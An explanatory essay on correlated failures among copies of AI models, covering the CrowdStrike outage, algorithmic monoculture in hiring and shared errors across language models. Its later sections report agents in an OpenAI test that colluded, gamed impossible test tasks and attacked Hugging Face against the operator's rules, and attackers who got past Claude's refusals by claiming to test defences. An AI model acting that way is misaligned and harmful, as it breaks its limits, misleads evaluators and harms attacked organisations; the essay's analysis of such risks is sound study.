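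Statisticians measure the difference by the variance of the share of units that fail:

variance = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

Here p is the probability that a unit fails, n is the number of units, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two units. ρ is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if the two units always fail together. Once one unit has failed, the chance that any given other unit has failed too is p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 1 per cent and ρ at 0.1, that is about 11 per cent.

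| ρ | Standard deviation of the number of failures among 1,000 units | Number of independent units that would spread the risk as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 2 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 |

Adding units shrinks only the 1/n term in the formula, so when the correlation ρ between units is 0.1, even a million units spread the risk no better than ten independent ones.

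A moderate correlation is also easy to overlook. In the beta-binomial, a common statistical model, a fleet with ρ = 0.1 has no failures on about 65 per cent of days, but more than 100 on about one day in 40. Independent machines would almost never go a day without a failure, so the riskier fleet looks more reliable on most days.

For copies of a model, ρ depends on what they are doing. Copies that translate different documents make mistakes at different times, and even copies with the same document may choose different words. But suppose a tax rule changes overnight and every customer of the AI tax adviser asks about it the next morning. If the model learned only the old rule and can't look up the new one, nearly every copy will give the same wrong answer. An attacker could also deliberately give many copies the same input. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al.,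 2018) warned that a single attack could make many robots fail at once if they had identical AI systems and received the same stimuli.

### The update that stopped 8.5 million computers

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024, a routine update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers running Falcon, the company's program for detecting attacks. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But many of CrowdStrike's customers ran essential services, so the outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and disrupted healthcare and banking (Insurance Journal, 2024).

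The fault was small. The Hacker News (2024) reports that a new type of update defined 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier updates of this type hadn't depended on the 21st input, so the mismatch had done no harm. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, CrowdStrike relied on tests it had done in March when it released the July update.

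CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, during which it had reached an average of about 1,800 of the affected computers every second. The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't yet received the update, but many of the crashed ones couldn't stay running long enough to download a fix. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that someone had to apply the fix to each computer by hand, unless the organisation's administrator could automate it. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1,000 people a year. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

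If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one computer in a thousand and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 8,500 machines instead of 8.5 million. AI developers can release a new model in stages too, but this works best when failures are obvious. A mistranslated dosage looks much like a correct one, and Epic's sepsis tool missed cases without crashing, so the hospitals that installed it had no obvious sign of the problem.

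### A better algorithm and worse hiring

Sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions even if nothing goes wrong with it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a simple hiring market in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where monoculture means growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

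In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose only one of three candidates is good. A recruiter ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks her first 68 per cent of the time, second 16 per cent and third 16 per cent. The two recruiters make their mistakes independently. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring her.

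| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 41% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 49% | 42% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42 per cent chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 44 per cent if both had kept their recruiters. The firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas a recruiter with an independent opinion would often have spotted a candidate the first firm had overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver's journey.

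They prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this result if the rankings meet two conditions. A firm choosing second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. And when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second.

The theorem shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that most algorithms are like it. In the example, the firms are worse off only if the algorithm ranks the good candidate first between 67 and 76 per cent of the time. A less accurate algorithm wouldn't attract both firms, and a more accurate one would be better than two recruiters even if both firms used it. The firms' combined chance of hiring her never falls by more than about 5 per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates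 the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves several other models of monoculture for future work.

Individual applicants may face more risk than firms do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate real résumés, then simulated a market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used the same model, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm picked one of the models at random, around 20 per cent got none.

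That 20 per cent doesn't measure unfairness, because all the firms were filling the same job and even perfect rankings would reject the same weak applicants. Monoculture also doesn't reduce the number of jobs, and Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that applicants can benefit from it on average, since about as many are hired and those with several offers have more choice. But when the shared model misjudges a good applicant, applying to another firm doesn't help, because that firm uses the same model.

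### Do rival models make different mistakes?

Using models from several developers would solve much of this problem if their mistakes were independent. Kim and colleagues tested whether they are, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers to count how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| | HELM collection | Hugging Face collection |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
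| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but if the link with accuracy has held, today's better models may agree even more.

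The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human students would also agree more often than chance. The answer key is also sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed, and concluded that some of the agreement came from flaws in the test. On one question, all 37 chose the same supposedly wrong answer.

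Kim and colleagues' figures also leave out how often two models are wrong at the same time. Suppose two models each miss 10 questions out of 100. They miss four of the same questions and give the same wrong answer to three of those, so by Kim and colleagues' measure they agree 75 per cent of the time. But those three shared mistakes are only 19 per cent of the 16 questions that at least one model misses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses this second kind of measure. It also uses other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, which gives a fairer baseline than random guessing.

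The overlap matters most when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked an answer correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They especially overrated models from their own developer. If a translation model makes five errors in 100 contracts, an independent checker that misses a fifth of errors would leave one, while a second copy of the same model might leave four or five.

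### One test and one repair

A high ρ also makes testing more efficient. If one copy reliably fails on a question, the others will too, so a tester needs to ask only one of them, whereas a licensing board has to examine each surgeon.

Customers can therefore share evidence. No single hospital could check the 60 million translations needed to show that dangerous errors are rarer than one in 20 million, but a thousand hospitals using the same model could check 60,000 each and combine their records. Combining the records of a thousand human translators would give only their average error rate, so one of them could still be dangerous.

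This works only if the hospitals give the model similar work. Suppose the model almost never makes a dangerous error in adults' prescriptions but gets one children's dosage in 10,000 badly wrong. If children's dosages make up one in 100,000 of the shared checks, the 60 million checks would include only 600 children's dosages, and we would expect 0.06 errors among them. The combined record would almost certainly be clean, and a children's hospital that relied on it would be making a serious mistake.

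Copies also differ in their users and tools. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dosage that a patient would accept, and the same mistake does more harm if the copy has permission to change medical records. If a hospital has trained its copy further, tests of the original are weaker evidence about that copy.

A single repair, like a single test, can apply to every copy. When one hospital reports a fault, the developer can correct the weights and send the new file to every customer, as Waymo did with its cars. But the corrected file may never reach stolen or open-weight copies. A repair can also introduce a fault, as a CrowdStrike update did when the company tried to improve its customers' protection. Further training can damage a model's old skills, so the developer has to repeat its earlier tests after each correction.

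A customer can protect itself against a bad update by keeping the previous version and a model from another developer. Storing a spare model costs little, and the customer doesn't need chips for it until the main model fails. But those chips may be hard to rent if thousands of other customers need to switch on the same day. The spare will also make some of the same mistakes as the main model, according to Kim and colleagues' results.

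### One attacker with many copies

Brundage and colleagues call an AI system "scalable" if, once it can do a task, more computing power or more copies would let it do the task many more times. Their example is a facial recognition system, which can watch many camera feeds for much less than the cost of hiring people. Scalability also helps criminals. Fraudsters usually have to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and spending hours on a message tailored to one victim. A model that can research people and write to them removes much of the need to choose.

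Copying a model also removes much of the need for accomplices, who have to be paid and may talk. If each accomplice had a 2 per cent chance of going to the police, a plot with 100 of them would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure. A conspirator who uses copies of a model instead has to get past its trained refusals, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. The company running the model may still notice, but not if the conspirator runs an open-weight model privately.

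Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack of this kind. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believes "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. The attackers got around Claude's refusals partly by claiming to be testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

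If those percentages refer to the hours people would have needed, the same number of hackers could attack five to ten times as many targets. If they refer to the number of commands, they mean much less, because ordinary hacking tools already send thousands of commands automatically. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so people still had to check its results. Anthropic corrected its account the next day, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

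Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts disagreed about how independently the AI had worked. Some security researchers argued that agents couldn't yet carry out long attacks without human help, and that the attackers had used familiar tools that defenders knew how to stop. SC Media noted that outsiders still needed an explanation of how Anthropic had identified the group, more detail on its success rate, and confirmation from the victims or a government. China's foreign ministry said the country doesn't support hacking.

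Anthropic could see the requests, so its claim that the campaign took place is credible. Its claims about who was behind it and how little work those people did themselves are harder to check. Doubts about what agents could do alone were more persuasive in 2025 than they are now, after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

### Who has to wait for repairs

Defenders can copy skills too. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its investigation. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system for finding flaws in software is useful for both attack and defence. If attackers use a publicly available model, a software company can run the same model on its own code first and find many of the same flaws. The company can also have the model search the source code, which attackers often can't see.

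Both sides need compute for this search, and large software companies can usually afford more of it than criminals can. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get every user to install it. The average number of known, unfixed flaws equals the rate of discovery multiplied by the average time a fix takes. If researchers find ten flaws a month and fixes take two months, 20 flaws are unfixed at any time. If AI raises discoveries to 100 a month, that number rises to 200, and keeping it at 20 would require cutting the time for a fix to six days.

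AI can help write and test the corrections, but installing them may require stopping a production line or getting a regulator's approval. In a scenario Brundage and colleagues imagined in 2018, automated tools first make well-defended corporate and government systems safer, and then criminals adopt the tools. Fully updated computers mostly resist the attacks, but most older phones, laptops and internet-connected appliances remain vulnerable.

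Compute therefore limits attackers most when they attack thousands of targets at once, and very little when they attack one. Repair time limits defenders in both cases. The defenders' disadvantage could shrink for a program that its maker still updates, because each flaw needs correcting only once and AI may eventually help find most of them. If the maker has gone out of business, there may be nobody left to correct the program.

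### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, many of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person telling them to. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

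The agents also faced the same problem. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security adviser who traces the incident to roughly 200 test tasks that were impossible to complete. Many of the agents looked for a way to pass anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored.

When the attack began, 533 agents were already in contact with one another. METR found that over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Identical weights can't fully explain this apparent correlation of close to 1, because the test involved several models, although one internal OpenAI model played the largest part. The agents could also read one another's messages, so an idea from one could reach hundreds of others.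 Copies that behave acceptably when tested alone may therefore behave differently in a group, which makes a test of one copy less informative.

METR judged that the agents together also reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Brundage and colleagues use "scalability" to mean doing the same task more times, but these agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tests to get information for the rest. METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped overall, since the agents sometimes got in one another's way and, during the period it studied, never found a general way to cheat the test. Dwarkesh Patel expected copies in an automated company to work together without conflicts of interest, and these agents mostly cooperated with one another, though they did so against the rules of the company running them.

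METR had too many records to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents to search them, though it describes such agents as often unreliable. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models involved in the incident. Kim and colleagues' findings about judges suggest that a model from another developer should repeat the search, in case GPT-5.6 Sol overlooks behaviour it is prone to itself.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised tighter limits on internet access, better isolation between agents and closer monitoring of their reasoning. These measures restrict what the agents can do, but they don't remove the willingness to join that so many of them showed. To remove it, OpenAI would have to find out which parts of training produced it and check that new training had corrected it. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of such an incident, including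 its causes in training, could take weeks or months.
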